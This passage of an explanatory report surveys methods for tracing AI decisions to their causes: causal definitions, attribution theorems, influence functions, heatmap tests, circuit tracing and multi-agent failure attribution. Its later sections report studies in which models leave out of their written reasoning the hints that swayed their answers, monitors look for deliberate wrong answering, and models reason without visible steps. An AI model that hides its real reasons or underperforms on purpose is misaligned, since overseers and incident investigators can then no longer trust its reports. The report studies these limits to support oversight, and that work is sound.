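*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole AI models. A model that duplicates another still gets a Shapley value of one half. The paper also proves that an auditor cannot in general establish from historical logs alone whether a model is redundant. The auditor has to run the models on chosen inputs.

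### What counts as an actual cause

Removing one thing at a time, which lawyers call the but-for test, fails for the alarm. It also fails when one fire burns down a house just before a second fire would have reached it, though most people would call the first fire the cause. To capture such judgements, *Causes and Explanations*, by the computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, describes a situation with structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. The alarm needs only one equation, which sets it to 1 if A or B is 1.

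Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition to three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the effect both happened.
2. With the cause changed, and possibly some other variables held at the values they actually had, the effect would not have happened.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

Sensor A alone fails the second condition because B also fired, so the alarm would have sounded whatever A did. If neither sensor had fired, the alarm would have stayed silent, so the pair is the cause and each sensor is only part of it. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, one can also suppose that B had not fired, which makes each sensor a cause in its own right. Halpern gives an example with the same structure, a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. If the fire needs both, all three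 versions count each as a cause. The simplified definition, unlike the Shapley value, therefore distinguishes cases where either event is enough from cases where both are needed.

Timing can change whether A and B count as causes. Suppose A fires a few milliseconds before B, and the alarm responds only to the first signal. Then B's signal did not trigger the alarm. If an investigator holds that fact fixed and removes A, the alarm stays silent, so A is a cause and B is not. To reach this conclusion, the investigator needs a log of which signal triggered the alarm.

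The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. If the engineer's model has separate variables for "only A fired", "only B fired" and "both fired", each sensor becomes a cause even under the simplified definition. Halpern considers this a strength, because adding these variables indicates that someone cares how the alarm came about. But it also means that two honest investigators with identical logs can disagree about the cause. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove a definition right, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

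A cause can also be more or less responsible for an outcome. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each voter less responsibility for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. At 6–5, any of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. At 11–0, five others would have to switch before one voter's choice mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. By the same measure, each alarm sensor has a responsibility of 1/2, which equals its Shapley value.

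*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause, and only actual causes, under Halpern's simplified definition. The method needs a known causal model without loops. A detector meets this requirement unusually well because its code and weights supply every equation. However, in the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3 to the power of the number of variables that feed into the effect. Fifteen variables would need about 14 million checks. For the lorry's 360 pixels, the number of checks would have 172 digits.

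Woydt and colleagues tested their method on models with up to 15 variables. That is too few for a neural network but could be enough for the chain around it, which includes the order, the area, the score, the threshold, the planner's rule and the operator's click.

### Shares of a score

Input attribution has an extra difficulty, because removing a tarpaulin from a picture requires putting something in its place, such as black pixels, average colours or a patch of field. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that researchers handle missing features in several ways and get very different shares, although they all cite the theorem that the Shapley value is unique.

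One version replaces a missing feature with a fixed baseline value. Another averages the model's output over the training examples that match the features already known. Sundararajan and Najmi apply the averaging version to a function that squares y and ignores x. In their data, only one rare example has x = 5, and it is also the only one with y = 5. Knowing either value identifies the example, just as either sensor triggers the alarm, so x and y get 11.25 each. Similarly, the muddy track could get a share of the lorry's score even if the detector ignored mud, because the tanks in the training pictures stood on mud.

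Conversely, a feature can have a large share without being a sign of a tank. Detectors can use features that have no statistical connection with the target, such as the brightness of the sky, to correct for weak morning light. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists popular attribution methods, including Shapley values, that give weight to such features. The weight may correctly reflect what the detector computes, but an investigator could easily mistake it for evidence that the feature indicates a tank.

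### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader limit. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the share it would get on its own.

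Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both. SHAP is based on Shapley values. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes of the score along a path from a baseline picture to the real one.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

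An example with one feature shows why the problem arises. Suppose two detectors differ only in how they respond to the greenness of a tarpaulin. The baseline greenness is 0, and the lorry's tarpaulin has a greenness of 0.8.

| Greenness | 0 (baseline) | 0.7 | 0.8 (the lorry) | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of detector P | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Score of detector Q | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

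Completeness requires the share of greenness to be 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.40 for both detectors. But with a slightly duller tarpaulin, P's score falls below the threshold of 0.60 and Q's rises. An investigator who knows only the share cannot tell which detector was on the drone, or whether a duller tarpaulin would have prevented the mark.

The general proof works in a similar way. For any behaviour near the input and any share, a rich enough class contains a model with both, because one can change a model far from the input until it gives the desired share. Bilodeau and colleagues then consider an investigator who uses the shares to decide between two hypotheses, such as "more green raises the score" and "more green lowers it". For each hypothesis, they take the investigator's lowest success rate across all models in the class that fit it. These two rates add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already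 achieves 0.5 for each hypothesis, so the shares guarantee nothing better than guessing.

A positive share therefore does not show that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a share of zero for the muddy track does not show that the detector ignores mud, though both inferences are common. Because the theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, a particular heatmap may still be accurate, but an investigator can't tell that from the heatmap. Failures also occur outside contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for one very simple family of curves, the sign of the share is wrong at least a quarter of the time.

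Despite this theorem, simpler methods can answer some questions. The slope of the score at the actual frame correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change, and for a linear model all the common methods work. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also proves impossibility results for slopes, and many of these apply to any explanation derived from the slope.

Attribution is also harder when features usually occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proposes giving shares to groups instead. For the lorry, that could mean one share for "dark cab and long green load". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable and complete. When two such features matter equally,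 each has a nearly equal chance of ranking higher after retraining. This is less of a problem for an inquiry into one archived model version, whose ranking need not change, than for anyone who wants to say what detectors trained on those pictures generally rely on, for whom it is serious.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the score is sensitive to one pixel. The investigator varies that pixel at random and reports that it matters if any run changes the output by more than a chosen amount. This test never raises a false alarm. The probability that it detects a real effect after n runs is at least

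1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the pixel may vary, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting a real effect. For ten pixels varied together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of runs needed for a chance above 90% at roughly 20,000. At 30 frames a second, the drone's own computer would need about eleven minutes to complete them.

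The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features, so the method can't explore all 360 pixels of the lorry at once. This number also depends on L, which is hard to determine for a real detector. If L is 10, even a single pixel takes 57 runs for a probability of 90%.

Narrow questions still take little computation to answer. An investigator can test whether a blue tarpaulin would have prevented the mark by recolouring the tarpaulin in the frame and running the detector once. The result is exact for that edited picture, but an edit can look unnatural and produce a score that no real blue tarpaulin would get.

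### The effect of leaving out one example

For training data, the simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect:

effect of an example = output after training on everything − output after training without it

Suppose a model learns a single number, the mean of its training data. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it learns 5 and always predicts 5. Without the 9 it would have learned 3, so the leave-one-out effect of the 9 is 2.

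For a neural network, this means retraining once for every example. Shaya's radar network would need 3,671 retrainings, one for each image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes such retraining as typically infeasible. Koh and Liang therefore adapted a shortcut from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which estimates the effect from the trained model alone.

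Influence functions treat removal as the end of a gradual change. Let θ stand for the weights, and suppose training has found the θ with the lowest average penalty. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. At the new lowest point the slopes must cancel out:

slope of the average penalty at θ + ε × slope of z's penalty at θ = 0

As ε changes, θ has to move so that the equation stays true. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

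H × (dθ/dε) + slope of z's penalty = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average penalty, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Solving for the movement of the weights gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ × slope of z's penalty

Each of the n examples has a coefficient of 1/n in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying dθ/dε by −1/n gives the estimated change in the weights. Multiplying that by the slope of the prediction with respect to the weights gives the estimated change in the prediction.

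For the mean, let the penalty for an example z be ½(θ − z)². Its slope is θ − z, and the curvature H is 1. At θ = 5, the slope for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so dθ/dε is 4. With ε = −1/3, the estimate is

5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67

The true value is 3. The exact path, θ = (5 + 9ε) / (1 + ε), is curved, and the influence function follows its tangent line at ε = 0. In this model the error shrinks as the dataset grows. With three examples the estimated change is a third too small, and with 3,671 it would be 0.03% too small.

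### Why the estimate fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the penalty is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. This holds for the mean but not for a deep network, whose penalty has many low points. Retraining the network from new starting weights can end at a different one, and the influence estimate applies only near the weights where the original training stopped.

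Valley floors can also be flat in some directions. H then has no inverse, and the formula fails, much like a division by zero. Engineers usually add a positive number, called damping, to the curvature, which makes the calculation possible but changes the result. In the example of the mean, a damping of 1 halves the movement, and the estimate without the 9 becomes 4.33.

The size of H is another obstacle. For a detector with 47 million weights, H has about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ entries and would fill 8.8 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by solving the equation iteratively, which introduces a further approximation.

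Engineers also often stop training before it reaches the lowest point. Suppose training on 2, 4 and 9 stops early, when the model's prediction is 4.4. If someone then removes the 9 and trains to the end, the prediction falls to 3, a change of 1.4. Finishing the training with the 9 would have raised the prediction to 5, so the change of 1.4 mixes the effect of removing the 9 with the effect of training for longer.

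Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The three largest were retraining from new starting weights, damping and unfinished training. The other two, the straight-line approximation and the approximate solution of the equation, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The researchers do not regard the three largest as errors because, in their view, influence functions answer a different question: how the trained network would change if it stopped fitting one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights as close as possible to what they were.

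That is a useful answer for an engineer looking for a mislabelled picture in the training set. An inquiry into the supplier's conduct would more likely ask what detector the army would have received if the picture had been left out. An expert witness who presents an influence score as the answer to that question overstates what the score shows.

Estimating the effect of removing a group of examples is a separate problem, because how much one example matters depends on which others remain. Removing both the 4 and the 9 leaves only the 2, so the model predicts 2. Adding up the two influence estimates gives a prediction of 4, and even adding up the exact leave-one-out effects gives 3.5. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds further terms to the estimate to account for this dependence. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) checks its group estimates against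 the question that Bae and colleagues identified, rather than against retraining.

Overdetermination is a problem here as well. Suppose the training set contains forty nearly identical frames from one video of a tank on a muddy track. Removing any one frame has an effect close to 0, but together the frames may be the reason that the detector associates mud with tanks.

Even the leave-one-out question is harder to define for a drone that keeps learning during its missions, because if the drone had not learned from a certain frame, it might have flown elsewhere and collected different pictures. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that this change in later data is part of the frame's effect. Retraining on the recorded pictures without that frame would miss it.

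### One dataset, many possible detectors

Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the pictures into batches, so training again on the same data with a different random seed gives a different detector. One detector might score the lorry at 0.64 and another at 0.57. The effect of removing a picture is therefore the difference between the range of scores possible with it and the range possible without it.

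*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a probability distribution and examines how the distribution changes when an example is removed. The removal may change the average output, the spread or the whole shape of the distribution. In a small curve-fitting experiment, the point with the largest effect on the average was not the one with the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the point that most affected the distribution moved the average only modestly but made the results of different runs much more uncertain, so an inquiry that looked only at averages would have overlooked that point.

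Random variation between training runs also makes the effect of a single picture very hard to measure. Suppose the lorry's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one picture lowers the average by 0.001. Someone would have to train the detector about 20,000 times with the picture and 20,000 times without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. If removing five hundred pictures lowered the average by 0.1, a few runs would be enough.

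Some researchers had concluded that influence functions do not work in deep networks, because their predictions matched the results of retraining poorly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and that a method should predict the distribution of retrained models rather than a single run. They also prove that influence functions do not require a convex loss. Another method, unrolled differentiation, follows an example's effect through every step of an actual training run. Under certain conditions, including long training with shrinking steps that ends at a local minimum, its result approaches the influence function, except for parameter changes along directions in which the loss is flat.

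Attribution methods add their own noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes randomness in training from randomness in the method, which may use random samples or shortcuts. Researchers commonly average over several runs to reduce both. *f-INE* (2025) instead defines an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can distinguish the distribution of training results with the example from the distribution without it.

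Fixing the seed and controlling rounding can make one training run repeatable, but removing a picture can still change the contents of every later batch, so the run without it may differ in more than the missing picture. Someone has to choose between leaving a gap in the batch and moving the next picture up, and the choice can change the score.

Kacianka and Pretschner expect a definite answer to whether Alice's texting caused a particular crash. For training data, the answer may be statistical. For example, four of a hundred detectors trained with five hundred additional examples of lorries under tarpaulins might have marked this lorry, compared with seventy of a hundred trained without them. A court can work with such figures, as it does with medical statistics, but they describe what the dataset tends to produce rather than the one detector the army flew.

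### Which limits are proved

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to every complete and linear method, including future ones, and faster computers will not change that. Researchers can avoid it only by giving up one of its conditions, which means using methods without those two properties, using simpler models, or testing one specific question directly.

Overdetermination is just as permanent, but it is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the facts about the alarm are all known and investigators lack only an agreed meaning of "cause". A military investigation manual could define the term in advance, for example by stating that each of two sufficient faults counts as a cause.

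Checking a proposed cause is also provably very hard in the worst case. That worst case may not arise in a particular system, where the chain of variables around a detector could be short enough to search completely.

As long as training involves chance, the effect of a training example is a distribution. How precisely investigators can measure it depends on how much computing time they have. If training a small radar network takes five minutes, retraining it 3,671 times, with a different image left out each time, takes about thirteen days on a single machine. That is feasible for a serious inquiry, though repeating it often enough to average out the noise may not be. For a large language model, even one retraining is usually infeasible.

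*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that influence functions perform poorly in their original form. This is a limitation of current methods, and no theorem rules out much better estimates for deep networks. Some of the apparent failures came from comparing an estimate with the result of a single noisy retraining.

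## Experiments on tracing a decision to its inputs and internal steps

Theorems about attribution rule out guarantees of correctness, but a method could still be right about most real detectors. To measure how often it is right, researchers need cases where they already know the cause. Ordinary pictures don't provide these, because nobody knows in advance which pixels produced the lorry's score of 0.64. Experimenters therefore plant a cause in the training data, or change part of the input or the model and observe how the output changes.

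### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

A saliency map, or heatmap, colours each pixel of a picture by its importance for the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of whether such maps depend on the model at all. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network ought to change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

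Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. They produced almost the same map however much of the network the researchers had randomized, and their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training. GradCAM and plain gradients, which measure how steeply the score changes with each pixel, passed both tests. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative shares stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a person could still make out the bird in the map. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate explanation.

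The test results depend on which pictures researchers choose. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation also passed on these. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, the kind of model on the drone. Passing shows only that a map changes with the model's weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

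### A watermark on the dogs

A stricter test is to plant a false clue and check whether the maps reveal that the model uses it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it was no help. The third had no watermarks.

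The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a network ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, where guessing gives 50%. These networks scored 92% on similar pictures, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the second set scored about 89% in both cases.

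A useful heatmap would therefore highlight the watermark much more for the first group of networks than for the second. None of the five tested methods did so to any great extent. Whenever a test picture had a watermark, that area received about twice the average importance per pixel, whichever set the network was trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in its importance, while whether it had been a useful or useless clue in training explained 2% or 3%. Networks trained without watermarks also produced maps that highlighted it, mostly more strongly than the other networks' maps did.

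The maps seem to have responded mainly to whatever stood out in the picture. When Clark and colleagues reversed the numerical scale for brightness, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without it. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before.

This casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when researchers used a heatmap to discover that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues don't dispute that the classifier relied on the watermark, but their results suggest that the heatmap would have highlighted it even if the classifier had not. Their experiment covers one kind of network, a few tasks and the methods' default settings. The maps did contain a faint, statistically clear trace of the difference in training, but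 an investigator with one heatmap of one lorry could not detect a trace that small. If the green tarpaulin is the brightest patch in a brown field, a heatmap may highlight it whether or not the detector associates green loads with tanks.

### Birds with missing wings

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compared attribution methods with a known answer for each picture. They generated artificial birds from separate parts, such as a beak and wings, trained a network to classify black-and-white pictures of them, and then removed one part at a time. They defined the true importance of the wings as the network's score with wings minus its score without them. Removing a part from an artificial picture leaves no hole or smudge, the usual problem with editing photographs.

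| Method | Agreement with the true importance (perfect = 1) | Telling important areas from random ones (chance = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.93 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Four of the six methods were close to chance on the second measure. LIME and KernelSHAP did much better because they first divide the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background. But they still could not identify which part of the bird mattered (first column). The methods did better on a simple task with three numbers as input, where the plain gradient reached 0.98. Across pictures, time series and tables, none of nine methods was consistently faithful.

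The scores depend on how true importance is defined. The definition used here gives two redundant parts, like the two alarm sensors, an importance of zero each, so a method that splits the credit between them would score lower. That could explain some of the poor agreement, but hardly the results at the level of chance.

### Changing one input and running the model again

Investigators can also use the experimenters' own test. If an investigator recolours the tarpaulin in the recorded frame and reruns the detector with everything else the same, any change in the score must come from the edit. The investigator should also recolour a patch of field of the same size. If that lowers the score just as much, the detector is probably reacting to the editing itself.

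*VLA-Trace* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It covers the target object, the gripper, the robot's body or the background in the images, for example with a coarse mosaic, and checks whether the robot can still do the task. The paper interprets each drop in performance according to which region was covered and what replaced it, because both affect how the image is damaged. Blanking out a table, for instance, damages it differently from blanking out a cup.

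In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) automated the procedure for a robot arm. For each camera image, they generated 100 random masks, blurred the masked regions, and measured how much the robot's next movement changed. They gave the highest scores to the regions whose blurring changed the movement most. They then calculated how many of the top-scoring regions lay on things irrelevant to the task, such as wall colour or reflections.

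The experiment covered 41 simulated tasks, 23 of them absent from the training data, with 25 attempts at each and five random seeds. The more a robot relied on irrelevant regions, the less often it succeeded, with a correlation of −0.77. This was the strongest result from five cut-offs, so it somewhat overstates the relationship. It also doesn't prove that the irrelevant regions caused the failures, because an unfamiliar task could independently make a robot both less successful and more easily distracted. Producing one map took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary decision, which is too slow during a mission but fast enough for an inquiry into a few frames. The simulator also supplied exact outlines of the irrelevant objects, which investigators of a real incident would have to draw themselves.

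### Finding a cause without knowing whether it is a good one

A rerun shows what influenced a decision, but not whether that influence was legitimate. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the legitimate influences are known in advance. They wrote a mock driving planner that brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its path, and gave it two deliberate faults that make it also brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. In 400 generated scenes, they removed one object at a time, reran the planner, and flagged every object whose removal changed the plan substantially.

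This experiment, which removed objects to see whether the plan changed, found 92% of the cases in which the planner relied on a mailbox or billboard. But only 34% of the flagged objects were such cases, because the experiment also flagged objects that should affect the plan, such as a car just ahead. Guo and colleagues then added a second check that uses each object's position, speed and type to estimate whether it could physically affect the vehicle's path. With both checks, 95% of the flagged objects should not have affected the plan, and the method still found 89% of such cases.

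They also examined SparseDrive, a public planner trained on recordings of human driving, using 81 frames from real traffic. On average, relevant road users influenced its plan 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame shifted the plan by 4.8% on average, slightly more than a typical relevant one (4.6%). The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the most influential of many irrelevant objects against an average relevant one. Still, it indicates that a planner that is sound overall can rely on the wrong object in a particular frame, which matters because an inquiry is about a particular frame. Suppressing the flagged objects increased the average distance from the human driver's path, the usual measure of accuracy, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, so a developer who watched only that score would hardly notice the change.

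The 95% precision applies only to a planner that Guo and colleagues wrote themselves, because nobody has a list of the planner's true bad habits for real traffic. They also removed objects from the planner's internal list without changing the camera images. On the drone, this would test whether the planner reacts properly to an "armoured vehicle", but it would not show why the detector mistook a lorry for one.

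### How an attribution graph is built

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to follow the steps inside a model, which removing inputs does not reveal. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for language models that produces an "attribution graph", a diagram of the steps from a prompt to the next token.

A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a list of active neurons means little to a person. The researchers therefore train a second network, whose units are called features, to imitate the layers of the model that process information at each position in the text. The training penalises inaccurate imitation and having many features active at once. As a result, only a few hundred features are active for each token, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or the idea of a capital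 city. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the second network had 30 million features.

Features alone don't reproduce the model exactly. For each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features miss, and they hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions in the text. With these adjustments, the imitation gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

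influence of A on B = activity of A × weight of the connection from A to B

A feature's input is the sum of the influences on it. In an invented example, "Dallas" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to "Texas", and another feature has an activity of 1 and a connection of −0.1 to "Texas". The input to "Texas" is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the graph shows that the positive part came from "Dallas".

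A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes those with little effect on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. Hundreds of nodes can remain. People then group related features by hand and name the groups, so the trace also depends on their judgement.

### Checking the graph by intervention

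An attribution graph describes the imitation model, and the original model might reach the same output in another way, so the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The attribution graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with "capital", to "Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the longer path, they suppressed the "Dallas" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, identified from a similar sentence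 about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The last result is strong evidence that an internal step representing the state helped to determine the answer. The experiment follows the same logic as recolouring the tarpaulin, except that the change is made inside the model. The researchers had also chosen and named their groups of features before they measured the effects, so they could not fit the groups to the results. Some other checks are weaker evidence because the technique holds the early layers at chosen values, which makes part of the agreement between graph and model automatic. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the actual output as the most important confirmation.

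The same method showed that a decision can come well before the output that expresses it. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them changed the final word of the second line, but only when done at the line break. An investigator who examined only the last step would have missed where the word was chosen. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

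### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues judge that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in those, they write, the graph covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

More formal checks gave mixed results. When Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature, the effects on other features tended to be largest where the graph predicted strong influence, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed features in both the imitation and the original model, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. On text where an 18-layer test model predicted the next token correctly but not very confidently, its best imitation, without the prompt-specific corrections, predicted the same token only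 half the time.

The graphs can miss important steps in a decision. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "B", 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step ran through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model sometimes gives an answer because something has suppressed its "can't answer" feature.

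If a language model at headquarters had summarised the drone's reports and called the lorry a tank, investigators would have to trace the prompt that led to that summary and could not choose another. The method would probably fail on it, since it succeeds on only a quarter of prompts. The investigators would also need access to the model's weights and a trained imitation of the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for this kind of tracing that works on popular models with public weights, which would help if the army used one of them.

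*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) copies internal states from one run of a robot model into another. The aim is to tell whether a model that reaches towards the wrong place selected the wrong object, or selected the right one and located it wrongly. States belonging to the object's name should affect the selection, while states belonging to the image can also affect the location. The design uses 156 swaps between paired inputs. An investigator of the drone might similarly distinguish a detector that misclassified the lorry from a tracker that attached a real tank's label to the wrong vehicle.

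Attribution scores for internal features need testing as much as heatmaps do. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that such scores describe a fixed model without any intervention. The paper tests the scores by setting features of the small language model GPT-2 to zero and measuring how the output changes.

### When a model writes down its reasons

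Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text may leave out what determined the answer, which would limit its value as a record for an inquiry, even though it is already in words and can be stored at no extra cost.

Researchers use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found that models usually did not mention the hints they had used.

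Suppose the language model at headquarters is given a picture of the lorry with the drone's label, "armoured vehicle". It gives the same answer as the label and writes that the long, low outline suggests a tank. If the investigators rerun the model without the label and it calls the vehicle a lorry, the label was decisive, and the stated reason left that out. They could not have learned this from the log. If the model picks its words partly at random, they should run it many times with and without the label and compare how often each answer appears.

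More recent tests use a second model as a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of them to 12 models. In some, the monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer, and has to detect an outside influence, such as a hint, an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose, or stored information about the user. Others test whether the reasoning shows which theorems the model applied to a problem. The theorem tests matter because a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but may have to write out the steps of a long calculation. Its chain of thought could therefore omit a hint and still be a fair record of difficult work.

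That defence is becoming weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists investigating incidents among the tasks that depend on good oversight. In December 2026 the institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Written reasoning is still a useful source of leads, but investigators should test those leads by rerunning the model.

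### Which agent failed, and when

Developers increasingly split work among several language models, or agents, that pass messages to one another. One might read the drone's reports, a second compare them with a map, and a third write the summary for the commander. If the summary is wrong, someone has to read the messages to find the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tests whether language models can do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, has logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of agents.

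*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a benchmark of 184 logs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from a hand-built one. Human experts discussed each log over several rounds until they agreed on which agent and step were responsible for the error. The benchmark's original methods gave a language model the whole log at once, had it go through the log step by step, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was about 50% for the agent and far lower for the exact step.

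*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains why the first score is easier to achieve. An agent may write many messages, so a method that picks the wrong message still gets credit if the right agent wrote it. If the agent at fault wrote 30 of the 50 messages in a log, picking a message at random finds the right agent 60% of the time and the right message 2% of the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that counts an answer as correct if it lies within a set number of steps of the true one. That score is reasonable for a developer who will read the surrounding messages anyway, but neighbouring messages can come from different agents with different owners.

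There may also be no single right answer. *A Mechanistic Study* defines the mistake as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Suppose the first agent misreports the lorry as a tank, and the second, whose task is to catch such errors, approves the report. Under this definition, the mistake is the first agent's, though many people would blame the second at least as much. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore presents a benchmark of 289 cases in which experts could give several valid attributions. Two other benchmarks are larger, with 2,500 and 9,500 cases, but programs generated their labels, and the paper questions whether such labels are reliable for long, complicated logs.

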